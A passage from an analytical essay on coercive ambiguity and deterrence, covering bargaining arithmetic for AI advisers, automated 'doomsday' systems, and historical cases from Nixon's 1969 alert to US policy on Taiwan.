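Suppose the target learns that the adviser is cautious and that the leader listens to it. The formula from the bargaining models, (p − q)c > v, shows why the effect depends on where the caution applies. As before, the target values the stake at v = 10 and would lose c = 100 in an attack. The slightly volatile leader attacks with probability p = 0.20 if the target defies him and q = 0.04 if it complies.

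| What the target believes | p (if defied) | q (if obeyed) | (p − q)c | Target's choice | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI restraint | 0.20 | 0.04 | 16 | Yields | 4% |
| Restraint towards everyone | 0.08 | 0.01 | 7 | Defies | 8% |
| Restraint only towards those who comply | 0.20 | 0.01 | 19 | Yields | 1% |

If the leader becomes more cautious towards everyone, he is less dangerous whether the target yields or defies him, but the difference between the two risks becomes too small to make yielding worthwhile. The target now defies him, and war becomes twice as likely as before. If he becomes more cautious only towards those who comply, that difference grows. He wins the concession at a quarter of the earlier risk, and he could now win any stake the target values at less than 19, up from 16.

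The leader need not lose leverage in the second case. With q at 0.01, the target yields as long as p stays above 0.11, so an adviser who lowered p from 0.20 to 0.12 would preserve the leader's leverage and cut the chance of war to 1%. The worst outcome occurs when the target believes the machine has reduced p to 0.08, but the leader ignores the machine and p is still 0.20. The target then defies him, and the chance of war is 20%.

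Schelling compared a threat that may go off by accident to a watchdog that becomes more likely to bite innocent passers-by as it becomes more likely to bite intruders. The leader in the first row of the table poses a similar risk, since he attacks those who obey him one-fifth as often as those who defy him. An adviser would be most useful if it helped him tell the two groups apart.

This kind of selective restraint is difficult to show. An adversary who can ask the system what happens if he complies can also ask what happens if he refuses, and he may decide that refusing is better. The leader would do better to publish one rule and hide the rest, for example that the system may never recommend attacking a state whose disarmament inspectors have certified. The target would still have to believe that the leader accepts the rule himself and that the system will recognise compliance. The target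 may doubt the system's ability to do so. In a wargame with human and automated forces, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. A machine that mistook a withdrawal for a regrouping would raise q, the chance of attack after compliance.

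### A public rule with a hidden draw

Someone who can check a rule can't necessarily foresee each act, though some of the worry about auditable systems assumes they can. A small game of the type economists use to study inspectors and cheats shows this. Each night a smuggler decides whether to run a cargo of weapons into a port, and a navy that wants to keep weapons out decides whether to search the channel. A search always catches a smuggler who is there. The navy loses 1 whenever it searches and 5 whenever a cargo gets through. The smuggler gains 2 if he gets through and loses 8 if the navy catches him.

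If the navy searches with probability s, a run is worth 2(1 − s) − 8s to the smuggler. That is zero when s is 0.2, so he stays at home if the chance of a search is any higher. The navy therefore gives the decision to a program and publishes the rule. Every evening the program draws a number from 1 to 100, and the navy searches if the number is 21 or lower. The smuggler would lose an average of 0.1 per run, so he doesn't sail, and the navy spends an average of 0.21 a night.

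An auditor with the log can check that the searches match the random draws, but even someone who has read the rule and the whole log can't tell in the afternoon whether the navy will go out that night. A published rule of searching every fifth night would be just as easy to audit, but the smuggler would sail on the other four nights.

Publishing the odds even helps the navy. If it published nothing and decided each night whether to search, the stable outcome would be for the smuggler to run a cargo on 20% of nights, just often enough to make the navy indifferent between searching and staying in harbour. The navy's average loss would then be 1 a night, nearly five times its loss under the published rule.

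Schelling described commitments of this form, in which the other player knows the odds but not the move. He also noted that randomised play fails if the enemy's intelligence service can reach the means of choosing, the records or the preparations that follow a draw. The navy would have to keep the number secret until the boats were out, and it couldn't fuel them in plain sight only on nights when they would search.

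The method suits acts that a government is willing to carry out, such as patrols, inspections and reconnaissance flights. It is harder to apply to war, because a leader whose program drew "strike" on a 20% chance could ignore the result or draw again, and his adversary would know that. A lottery over an act the leader dreads is believable only if he can't stop it.

### Machines that bind their owner

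That is the reason for Schelling's "little black box" with its roulette wheel. Unlike an adviser, the box takes away the leader's freedom to choose, so that nobody can doubt the threat. Schelling added that such a tactic may be less risky the more automatic it is, because the enemy has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

The box works only if the daily chance of war is low. At 1% a day, the risk is about 7% over a week and 26% over thirty days, which gives the target a strong reason to hurry. A target that needs two days to withdraw its troops would face a risk of about 2% while doing so. At 50% a day, the same target would face a 75% chance of war even if it started withdrawing at once, so giving in would hardly protect it. Schelling concluded that a threat that starts to carry itself out as soon as it is made defeats its own purpose if it is too big.

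The doomsday machine, which Herman Kahn described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), destroys everyone if a forbidden act occurs, without any further decision. Unlike the black box, which suits compellence, it suits deterrence. The case for such a device, as Johnson sets it out, is that a rational leader might not retaliate if doing so would mean their own destruction, so only a weapon that nobody can recall makes the threat believable. He adds that backing down from something outside both leaders' control may damage a leader's reputation less than backing down from a rival. Experiments can test whether people do find automated threats more believable.

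A doomsday machine's trigger is public, so an adversary also knows what he can do without setting it off. If the trigger is a nuclear explosion on the owner's soil, even a cautious adversary can take any step short of that. To deter the smaller challenges that make up most crises, the owner must then rely on ordinary threats, which the adversary may doubt.

A leader can claim that a military response is automatic without building a system that makes it so. According to a Belfer Center article on Schelling, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that if Western tanks moved to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus, and Harriman went home urging caution.

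The Soviet Union later built something closer to a real doomsday machine, called Perimetr or the Dead Hand. By most accounts it was only partly automatic. In a crisis, leaders could switch it on. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Moscow kept Perimetr secret, which makes little sense for a doomsday machine, because a system can't deter people who don't know it exists. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said it had another purpose, which was to let leaders wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching in haste, because they knew that retaliation was certain.

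Interest in such systems may return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* cites the Dead Hand as a precedent and suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. These states have the most to fear from a first strike that kills their leaders and the least ability to deter others with conventional forces. Less drastic versions are easier to imagine, and Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the possibility that states will threaten automatic responses to violations of their airspace or of contested waters. In the RAND game, according to DefenceTalk's summary, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. A leader could therefore adjust a system's autonomy to look more or less dangerous, provided the adversary could see the setting.

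### Whether AI removes uncertainty or adds it

Among specialists, Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, comes closest to arguing that AI removes useful uncertainty. He worries more about the adversary's software than the leader's. If planners in Beijing or Pyongyang believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI tools let them predict what Washington will do, they may discount American statements and even military moves, making it hard to bluff. A president who refused all AI advice would still face this problem, because a rival's forecasts can draw on decades of public American decisions. Cronin thinks accurate forecasts of the danger of war might strengthen deterrence, while faulty ones could make a blockade or invasion of Taiwan look safe. He says the outcome will depend on the data and that nobody yet knows what it will be.

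A larger group of writers expects AI to add dangerous uncertainty. Zatsepina argues that it will make nuclear decisions harder to predict because states don't mean the same thing by deterrence. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy openly aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it includes early action to stop an opponent as well as the threat of a later response. Software built on the Western meaning might misclassify a Russian move meant to restrain an opponent as the start of a war. Zatsepina acknowledges that her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about which systems Russia has put to use.

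Just Security's article raises a related concern, that relying on automated systems could weaken a state's ability to send and read signals of resolve. These systems are good at counting missiles, but in the Cuban missile crisis John F. Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, and he couldn't learn that by counting missiles. In The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*, the difficulty is that nobody can count algorithms the way they count tanks. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, thinks the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception, although it expects events on the ground, more than the presence of AI, to drive escalation.

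RAND (2020) discussed an AI adviser on escalation in workshops and judged that one could be feasible by 2040, at least for some decisions. One group of participants, labelled "Subversionists", worried mainly that an adversary would trick the system, which they thought could be either stabilising or destabilising. A rival who can feed false data to an AI adviser has some influence over its advice, and may be able to predict the leader better than the leader's own staff can.

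Much of the uncertainty these writers describe wouldn't help a coercer, who benefits when the target is unsure what he will do if it refuses. Misread signals, spoofed sensors and clashing doctrines instead leave the target unsure whether an attack has already begun and whether giving in would stop it. This uncertainty raises q as readily as p, and a frightened target may decide to strike first.

Syed Ali Abbas of CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, argues that AI makes war look more calculable than it is. Software turns incomplete intelligence into rankings and probabilities, which are easier to use but hide the doubt behind them. He points to simulations in which the advice changed with the model, the assumptions and the information provided. Leaders who believe they can calculate losses and control escalation may take risks that a clear view of the uncertainty would have discouraged.

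This would matter most for vague commitments, which work partly because people plan for the worst when they don't know the odds. For example, a target might think the chance of attack is 1% if it complies and somewhere between 5% and 30% if it refuses. If an attack would do 100 units of harm and the target plans for 30%, complying reduces its expected harm by 29, so it gives up a stake worth 10. If an AI tool replaces the range with a single estimate of 8%, complying reduces expected harm by only 7, so the target refuses. The leader's ambiguity no longer works, even though his intentions haven't changed and the estimate may be no better than a guess.

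Keay argues that this misuses the technology. He simulated a war between the United States and China over Taiwan by running a language model hundreds of times under varying conditions, then studied the spread of outcomes. Nuclear first use tended to occur when defeat in the region looked imminent, well before the survival of the state was at stake, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or further bargaining. He expects AI to show the ways a crisis could go without removing the uncertainty. An adversary who took these possibilities seriously might be more careful, because they would include a risk of nuclear war even if no president had ever threatened it.

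## Historical evidence on leaders thought to be mad

A few leaders have tried to seem mad, and rivals have thought several others mad whether or not they were trying to seem so. Their crises are relevant to whether ambiguity helps (conditions 1 and 5). None of these leaders had an AI adviser, though some had human advisers whom their rivals watched closely.

### Nixon's threat to Hanoi

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and wanted to end the Vietnam War quickly. According to Burr and Kimball (2015), he asked North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South when the Americans left, so that the government in Saigon had a decent chance of lasting another two to five years. Hanoi refused. Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman later recalled that Nixon had a plan to change Hanoi's mind, which he called the Madman Theory. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything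 to stop the war". His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected Ho Chi Minh to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

Nixon drew on the example of Dwight Eisenhower, whose vice president he had been. Eisenhower believed he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through India's prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. When the State Department searched its files in 1965, it found only vaguer signals that could be read as such a warning. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong. Nixon may therefore have learned the strategy from a case in which it had not actually worked.

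The threats grew over nine months. In February 1969 military planners proposed a list of steps to frighten Hanoi, including a visit to the Far East by experts in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In March Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, sent Nixon a paper on Vietnam strategy, which argued that the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's arms supplier, could do much to end the war. It recommended making Moscow worry that Washington was "losing our patience and may get out of control". That spring the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines, hoping that Hanoi would expect a blockade of Haiphong, its main port. Hanoi didn't change its position. In July Nixon privately warned Hanoi, through a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, that he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" unless the Paris talks produced a solution by 1 November.

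White House staff meanwhile drafted a plan, known as DUCK HOOK, to mine North Vietnam's ports and bomb its cities. One paper from September listed nuclear strikes on three mountain passes into Laos and on the railways to China. In October Nixon called the operation off. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had told him that a similar military plan would not be decisive and might lose more than 100 bombers in five days. Large anti-war demonstrations were also due in mid-October and in November, and Nixon feared the reaction if he escalated between them.

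Nixon replaced the attack with a nuclear alert. In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders that their actions should be "discernible to the Soviets" without being threatening. From 13 to 30 October, bombers stood ready on the ground, some units kept radio silence, and American warships shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading for Haiphong. In the last few days, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over Alaska. According to Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002), the White House hid the alert from the American public and from allies, and even the commanders running it could only guess at its purpose.

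Moscow did not put pressure on Hanoi, and Hanoi did not change its position in the Paris talks. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute concern among the Soviets. Historians still disagree about how much Moscow noticed. Burr and Kimball found no mention of the alert in the memoirs of Soviet officials, though a report from the time shows that the Soviet navy had spotted American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) cites later interviews in which Soviet policymakers said they knew that American forces were changing status around the world but had no idea why.

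Americans could not agree on the reason either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians, with full access to the classified record, found no definitive explanation. The two theories are that Nixon wanted to scare Moscow into pressing Hanoi, or that he wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. The Soviet Union and China were in a border conflict, and American intelligence had heard that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Evidence from the time favours the Vietnam theory. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "signal-type activity" under way around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam, and an early planning paper for the alert mentioned the 1 November deadline. But General Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior officer, complained a week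 after the alert that he could not judge its success because he didn't know its objectives.

Soviet officials had even less information. When Nixon met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that month, he said that the United States expected to open trade and eventually diplomatic relations with China, and then turned to Vietnam, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Soviet officials who had noticed the bombers could have connected them with either subject.

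Nixon's reputation also did not suit the role of madman. Kissinger (1969) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* that Dobrynin had told him in June that the administration's deliberateness impressed him, and that Moscow preferred dealing with careful planners because they were more predictable. Dobrynin may have been flattering his host, but Seitz and Talmadge also quote a Soviet official who said that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions through alerts and leaks.

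The alert was dangerous. The military had already scheduled a worldwide exercise in nuclear command for the same weeks, and intelligence officials worried that the Soviets might pick up a practice launch message while real bombers were on alert. Laird cut the exercise back to the Washington area. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri report safety lapses, including a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52, and find that commanders resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked. In Schelling's rowing boat, the companion picks up the oars because he can feel the boat rocking. The risk in October 1969 was beyond control, but it gave Nixon no leverage because the Soviets could hardly detect it.

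The episode is weak evidence on whether a leader who convincingly seemed mad would have succeeded, because Nixon's signal was faint, his demand was unclear, and he let his own deadline pass.

### Missed signals and doubted threats

Seitz and Talmadge argue that the madman strategy usually fails for one of three reasons. The target may miss or misread the signal, as Moscow did in 1969. It may understand the threat but not believe it. Or it may believe the threat but expect the same treatment after giving in, which is the assurance problem that the bargaining models describe.

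Their main example of disbelief is Nikita Khrushchev. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to make West Berlin a "free city". Otherwise he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending their right of access, which might mean war. He drank heavily, shouted at diplomats and threatened nuclear war over dinner. Some Western officials did think him unstable. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had said in 1956 that Khrushchev was often drunk and could be expected to "commit irrational acts". Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, compared him to Hitler.

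Others thought Khrushchev was performing. A State Department report of March 1959 called his mood swings strategic, and Nixon, then vice president, concluded after meeting him that July that the table-pounding was for show. Khrushchev had also moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin to intimidate Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them at the time. He withdrew his Berlin ultimatum in September 1959. He tried again in 1961, when he threatened to wipe out West Germany and ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time the bomb exploded, in late October, he had already settled for a wall around West Berlin.

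Seitz and Talmadge treat the Berlin crisis as a plain failure of credibility, but McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) finds that Khrushchev's reputation had some effect. The Pentagon thought in November 1958 that Soviet military action was likely, and Eisenhower took part in planning for war. British officials were worried enough to want to recognise East Germany and negotiate new terms of access to Berlin. Eisenhower refused because he thought retreating would gravely damage America's reputation and international position.

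In McManus's interpretation, the two allies saw Khrushchev similarly but valued Berlin differently. Suppose, as a made-up example, that both governments thought refusing him carried a 10% chance of war and conceding carried none, and that war would mean a loss of 100 for each of them. Refusing would then mean an expected loss of 10 for each. A government that valued its position in Berlin at 8 would concede, while one that valued it at 30 would stand firm, and Khrushchev needed both to concede.

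Khrushchev's temper probably also frightened people less over time. McManus cites work by the political scientist Seanon Wong on face-to-face diplomacy in the Berlin crisis, which found that anger can affect bargaining when a usually calm leader shows it. Western officials who saw Khrushchev rage at meeting after meeting grew more inclined to think he was acting.

Allies can also weaken a wild threat. After China entered the Korean War in 1950, Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Four days later Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, came to Washington to talk him out of using them, and Truman eventually promised not to do so without consulting Britain. A leader who doesn't tell his allies about a threat avoids this pressure, but he has to hide his preparations, which is partly why Nixon's alert was so hard to interpret.

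### Mad about one thing or about everything

McManus thinks that asking whether the madman strategy works is too crude, because people call leaders mad for different reasons. She separates leaders who calculate rationally but want extreme things from leaders who sometimes act without weighing the consequences. This follows Ellsberg's distinction between abnormal payoffs and unpredictability. She adds the question of how far the madness extends. It is situational if it concerns one issue or appears only under provocation, and dispositional if it affects everything the leader does.

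The four combinations lead a target to expect different things.

| How rivals see the leader | If they defy him | If they comply | McManus's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme wants on one issue | War almost certain | Lasting peace | Hitler, 1938 |
| Irrational when provoked | War possible | Peace | Khrushchev, 1958–59 |
| Extreme wants on everything | War almost certain | More demands, war later | Saddam Hussein, 2001–03 |
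| Irrational at any time | War possible | War still possible | Qaddafi, 1980s |

In the earlier formula, situational madness raises p, the chance of attack after defiance, but leaves q, the chance of attack after compliance, low. Dispositional madness raises both. McManus therefore predicts that extreme preferences on a single issue help a leader most, a temper when provoked helps somewhat, and either kind of dispositional madness hurts.

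Hitler is her favourable case. In September 1938 he demanded the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where most ethnic Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote early that month that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he showed no signs of insanity. Chamberlain and his officials saw him as a man with fixed and abnormal values, and Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland meant war.

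Chamberlain also hoped that giving way would bring peace. Hitler had disclaimed any further territorial demands and had told him that he did not want to rule other peoples. Chamberlain told his inner circle that he believed this, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had expressed a similar view in March. Some British officials disagreed, and Chamberlain may have overstated his trust to win support for the Munich agreement, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands. McManus argues that any need to overstate it shows how much trust in Hitler's assurances mattered.

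Hitler's success is weak evidence for ambiguity, because Chamberlain thought he knew what Hitler would do whether or not his demands were met. A leader with an entirely predictable adviser could make the same kind of threat, as long as rivals believed he wanted one thing badly enough to fight for it. Hitler's advantage ended when he occupied Prague, which showed rivals that his aims were not limited. Britain declared war on Germany over Poland in September 1939.

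Saddam Hussein was in the opposite position. The United States wanted proof that he had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he had forced out the United Nations inspectors in 1998. In November 2002, British defence intelligence described him as a "judicious political calculator" who was by no means irrational, but also as a risk-taker who wanted to expand his power and compared himself to Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin. George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could contain him. Saddam readmitted inspectors in late 2002, but the United States still invaded in 2003, because Bush's officials had come to expect a war with him sooner or later and preferred to choose the time.

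Bill Clinton's administration had faced the same dictator and judged that pressure could contain him because he cared most about staying in power. A leader's reputation for madness evidently depends on who is judging him as well as on how he behaves, which makes it hard to build deliberately.

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, claimed the Gulf of Sidra as territorial waters and sponsored terrorism. Ronald Reagan called him the "mad dog of the Middle East", and American diplomats had wondered as early as 1977 whether he had gone insane. Officials thought he might lash out at any time. Reagan sent the navy into the gulf, and in 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, he ordered air strikes on Libya. One target was the compound where Qaddafi lived, and the White House had a statement ready in case he died. He survived and ruled for another 25 years. McManus infers that Reagan's officials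 wanted to remove Qaddafi more than to influence him, because they thought influence was impossible.

The four cases fit McManus's predictions, but they also fit a simpler explanation based on military strength. Hitler and Khrushchev had armed forces that could devastate their opponents, while Saddam and Qaddafi were far weaker than the United States. So the two leaders whom rivals saw as mad in general were also the two who were safest to attack. McManus accepts that Washington might have been more cautious if they had been stronger. She replies that fear of Saddam growing stronger was a main reason for the invasion, and that Washington would probably have tolerated more from both men had it not thought them mad in general. Her reply is plausible, but four cases can't test it when strength and type of madness line up exactly.

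### Trump

Donald Trump has praised unpredictability more openly than any other recent president. In his first term he demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons and threatened it with "fire and fury" and total destruction. In 2018 he changed course, met Kim Jong Un in Singapore and spoke of a special bond with him. Trump later said that people had called his approach crazy and that it had brought Kim to the table. North Korea carried out no nuclear or intercontinental missile tests between late 2017 and 2020, when Seitz and Talmadge published their article, but it enlarged its arsenal and went on testing shorter-range missiles. Seitz and Talmadge suspect that Kim paused the tests because he no longer needed them or because he wanted a summit. They also admit that North Korea was never likely to disarm, so its refusal doesn't show that a steadier president would have done better.

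Trump's advisers offer a human parallel to a restraining AI adviser. While Trump was threatening war, his defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said in Seoul that the American goal was not war, and his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, said there was no imminent threat of it. Seitz and Talmadge think this made Trump's threats less believable. Trump tried to undo the effect by announcing that Tillerson was "wasting his time" on diplomacy. Kim had to guess how much influence the advisers had, as a rival would have to guess about an AI adviser. Unlike Mattis's and Tillerson's public statements, though, an AI adviser's recommendations would normally stay secret.

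Trump wanted Iran to end both its support for armed groups abroad and its missile programme, and to accept tighter nuclear limits. He withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying, and imposed heavy sanctions. His actions did not consistently match his threats. He called off a strike at the last minute in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, and did not retaliate that September for a suspected Iranian attack on Saudi oil facilities. In January 2020 he had Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders, killed in a drone strike. In response, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, injuring more than two dozen people. Over the same period it reduced its compliance with the nuclear agreement and conceded nothing on missiles or armed groups. Seitz and Talmadge explain this mainly by a lack of assurance,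 because Trump had abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping.

In June 2025, during his second term, Trump sent bombers against three Iranian nuclear sites a few days after saying that nobody knew what he would do. His threat had turned out to be real, so Tehran had more reason to believe the next one. But the two countries were at war in February 2026. Disbelief is a poor explanation for this second failure to reach a settlement. Iran may have expected attacks whatever it conceded, or it may have valued its programme more than it feared war. The outcome alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

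Trump could use the method more often and at less risk in trade. In April 2025, after he announced sweeping tariffs, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the approach as "strategic uncertainty", meaning that the other side shouldn't know where the negotiation would end. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) found the same three weaknesses here. Trump softened the most extreme tariffs when markets fell, and traders joked that "Trump Always Chickens Out". Canada couldn't tell what would satisfy him, since he complained in turn about defence spending, fentanyl and unfair trade. It also had little reason to trust a new deal, because he was attacking an agreement he had negotiated himself in his first term.

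Britain did make concessions. Seitz and Talmadge attribute them to American economic strength rather than to Trump's behaviour, and expect stronger partners such as China and the European Union to resist. That may be right, but if American power explains every success and the president's erratic conduct explains every failure, no result could count in favour of the strategy. A fair test would compare the results with what a steady president with the same economy would have got from the same countries, which nobody can observe.

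### Comparing many leaders

Statistics can help with this problem by comparing leaders who have a reputation for madness with those who don't. McManus did this in *Crazy like a Fox?*, published in the British Journal of Political Science in 2021. She used news reports' descriptions of each leader to measure reputation instead of mental health. Psychologists often disagree even about patients they see in person, so diagnosing a foreign leader would be harder still, and rivals react to what they believe about a leader.

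McManus then looked at general deterrence (whether other states challenge the leader's country in the first place) and crisis bargaining (who gets their way once a confrontation has begun). In her summary, leaders with a reputation for madness did worse at general deterrence, and in crises the reputation mostly made no difference or did harm. The possible exceptions in crises were leaders with strong armed forces and only a slight reputation for madness.

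Those exceptions match the bargaining arithmetic. A slight reputation for madness can raise p without raising q much, as with the slightly volatile leader in the earlier table. Strong armed forces raise c, the cost of being attacked. In the earlier example, if c doubles from 100 to 200, the target yields when complying cuts the chance of attack by more than five percentage points, instead of ten.

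The deterrence result also helps answer an objection to any study of crises. Leaders choose which crises to enter, and most of a frightening leader's victories may come before a crisis starts. Suppose a volatile leader makes demands on 100 states. Sixty give in quietly, and 10 of the 40 that resist give in later. A steady leader makes the same demands. Thirty states give in quietly, and 28 of the 70 that resist give in later. Counting only open crises would give the steady leader a 40% success rate and the volatile one 25%, although the volatile leader got his way with 70 states and the steady one with only 58.

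But McManus found that volatile leaders faced more challenges from other states. If they frightened others into quiet obedience on that scale, we would expect fewer. The objection could still hold if states that give in on one issue compensate by provoking the leader on another, though that seems unlikely.

The possibility that conflict produces the reputation is harder to rule out. Newspapers may call a leader mad because he is always in disputes, or because he has just lost one badly. Leaders with a reputation for madness would then face more challenges in the data even if the reputation had no effect. Counting only reports printed before a dispute began would help, but less so in long rivalries, where earlier fighting prompts later insults. Hostile governments also encourage such descriptions. Bush had an incentive to call Saddam a madman while preparing to invade Iraq.

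News reports also blur the distinctions that McManus treats as decisive in her case studies. In 1938, British officials used the word "mad" for a man they believed to be rational. A score based on such words groups leaders obsessed with one province with leaders expected to attack at random. If the first kind of reputation helps a leader and the second kind harms, the average effect could be harmful and hide the benefit. McManus acknowledges that earlier work, including her own, either defined madness narrowly or did not define it.

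McManus's statistics are therefore evidence against seeking a general reputation for wildness, but they are weaker evidence about leaders thought to be fanatical about one issue. Few leaders of either kind have left detailed records. The four leaders in her case studies were all dictators, and she leaves open whether an elected leader, whom advisers, opponents and the press can contradict in public, could acquire such a reputation.

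## Historical evidence on deliberately vague commitments

A leader doesn't have to be unusual to keep a commitment vague. The United States has avoided a formal promise to fight for Taiwan under presidents as different as Jimmy Carter and Donald Trump. In 1991 George H. W. Bush, whom few people considered volatile, left Iraq unsure whether he would answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. These cases are evidence on whether ambiguity helps (conditions 1 and 5). They also show that a government can be vague because it is hiding a decision or because it hasn't made one. An AI adviser would affect these two kinds of vagueness differently.

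### American policy on Taiwan

American policy on Taiwan used to be clear. According to a Hudson Institute opinion article, Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait when the Korean War began in June 1950. A defence treaty followed in 1955. Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended the treaty at the start of 1980. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to the island but does not commit the United States to fight for it. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* describes how Washington has since declined to say whether it would intervene if China gave up on "peaceful reunification" and attacked.

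Washington uses ambiguity about defending Taiwan to restrain Taipei as well as Beijing. Rovner (2021), in *Ambiguity Is a Fact, Not a Policy*, explains that Washington also wants to assure China that it has not given Taiwan permission to declare independence. RUSI's *US Policy on Taiwan and the Perils of ‘Strategic Ambiguity’* describes how George W. Bush pressured Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, in 2003 because he feared that Chen would speak irresponsibly about independence. Rovner cites a survey suggesting that a firm American guarantee would make Taiwanese people fight harder but also make them more willing to support independence. A guarantee might therefore strengthen Taiwan's defence but also make an invasion more likely.

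US ambiguity about defending Taiwan covers several different crises. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Return to Strategic Ambiguity* (2025) raises separate questions about how the United States would respond to an invasion, a blockade, a limited missile strike or the seizure of an offshore island. A president might have a firm view on one of these and none on another, and Beijing can't tell which.

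In September 2022, Joe Biden told 60 Minutes that American forces would defend Taiwan against an invasion, as Responsible Statecraft recounts. This seemingly clear commitment still left Beijing to guess whether he would keep his word and whether the next president would feel bound by it. Rovner had argued a year earlier that such promises do not last long, because nobody knows who will be in office when the crisis comes.

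Around his summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Trump instead said that only he knew the answer. Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), called the result "unstrategic ambiguity". Trump had delayed an arms package for Taiwan and reportedly postponed a call to its president, Lai Ching-te, to avoid angering Beijing.

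American officials insisted that Taiwan policy had not changed. In June the diplomat Michael DeSombre said that Trump still backed the Six Assurances, which Ronald Reagan's administration gave Taiwan in 1982, but named no date for the arms sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). In September the ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that Trump had not changed the policy (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*). When Xi visited the White House that month, he and Trump did not discuss Taiwan in detail (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*).

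The formal policy is therefore unchanged in late 2026, but the source of the doubt has partly shifted. Earlier presidents implied that the government had made no commitment either way. Trump's remark implies that an answer may exist and that only he has it, so Beijing has to judge his intentions as well as the policy. A commentary in the South China Morning Post argued in March that the old ambiguity existed to deter an attack, whereas Trump wanted Taiwan as a bargaining chip. If Beijing came to agree, the doubt would lower its estimate of the chance of American intervention, and ambiguity helps a coercer only when it raises that estimate.

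Doubt about American strength can also make ambiguity a weaker deterrent. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* notes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy concedes that China could, in some scenarios, gain such an advantage that defending Taiwan would be impossible. Even if a president keeps his intentions unclear, Beijing won't fear a response that it thinks he is unable to carry out.

The lack of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is about equally consistent with deterrence by ambiguity, deterrence by a firm guarantee, and Chinese weakness. China hasn't invaded since Washington made its commitment vague, and James Steinberg credits the policy with promoting prudence on both sides of the strait (quoted in Taipei Times, 2024). But China didn't invade during the 25 years of the defense treaty either. For much of the time since, it lacked the forces to do so, and it may have preferred to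 wait.

### The warning to Iraq

In January 1991, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, Saddam Hussein had large stocks of chemical weapons, which he had often used against Iran in the 1980s. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and offered him a letter from President Bush. Bush wrote that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or took terrorist action against the coalition. Baker added that if Iraq used such weapons, the United States would aim to eliminate its regime. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible.

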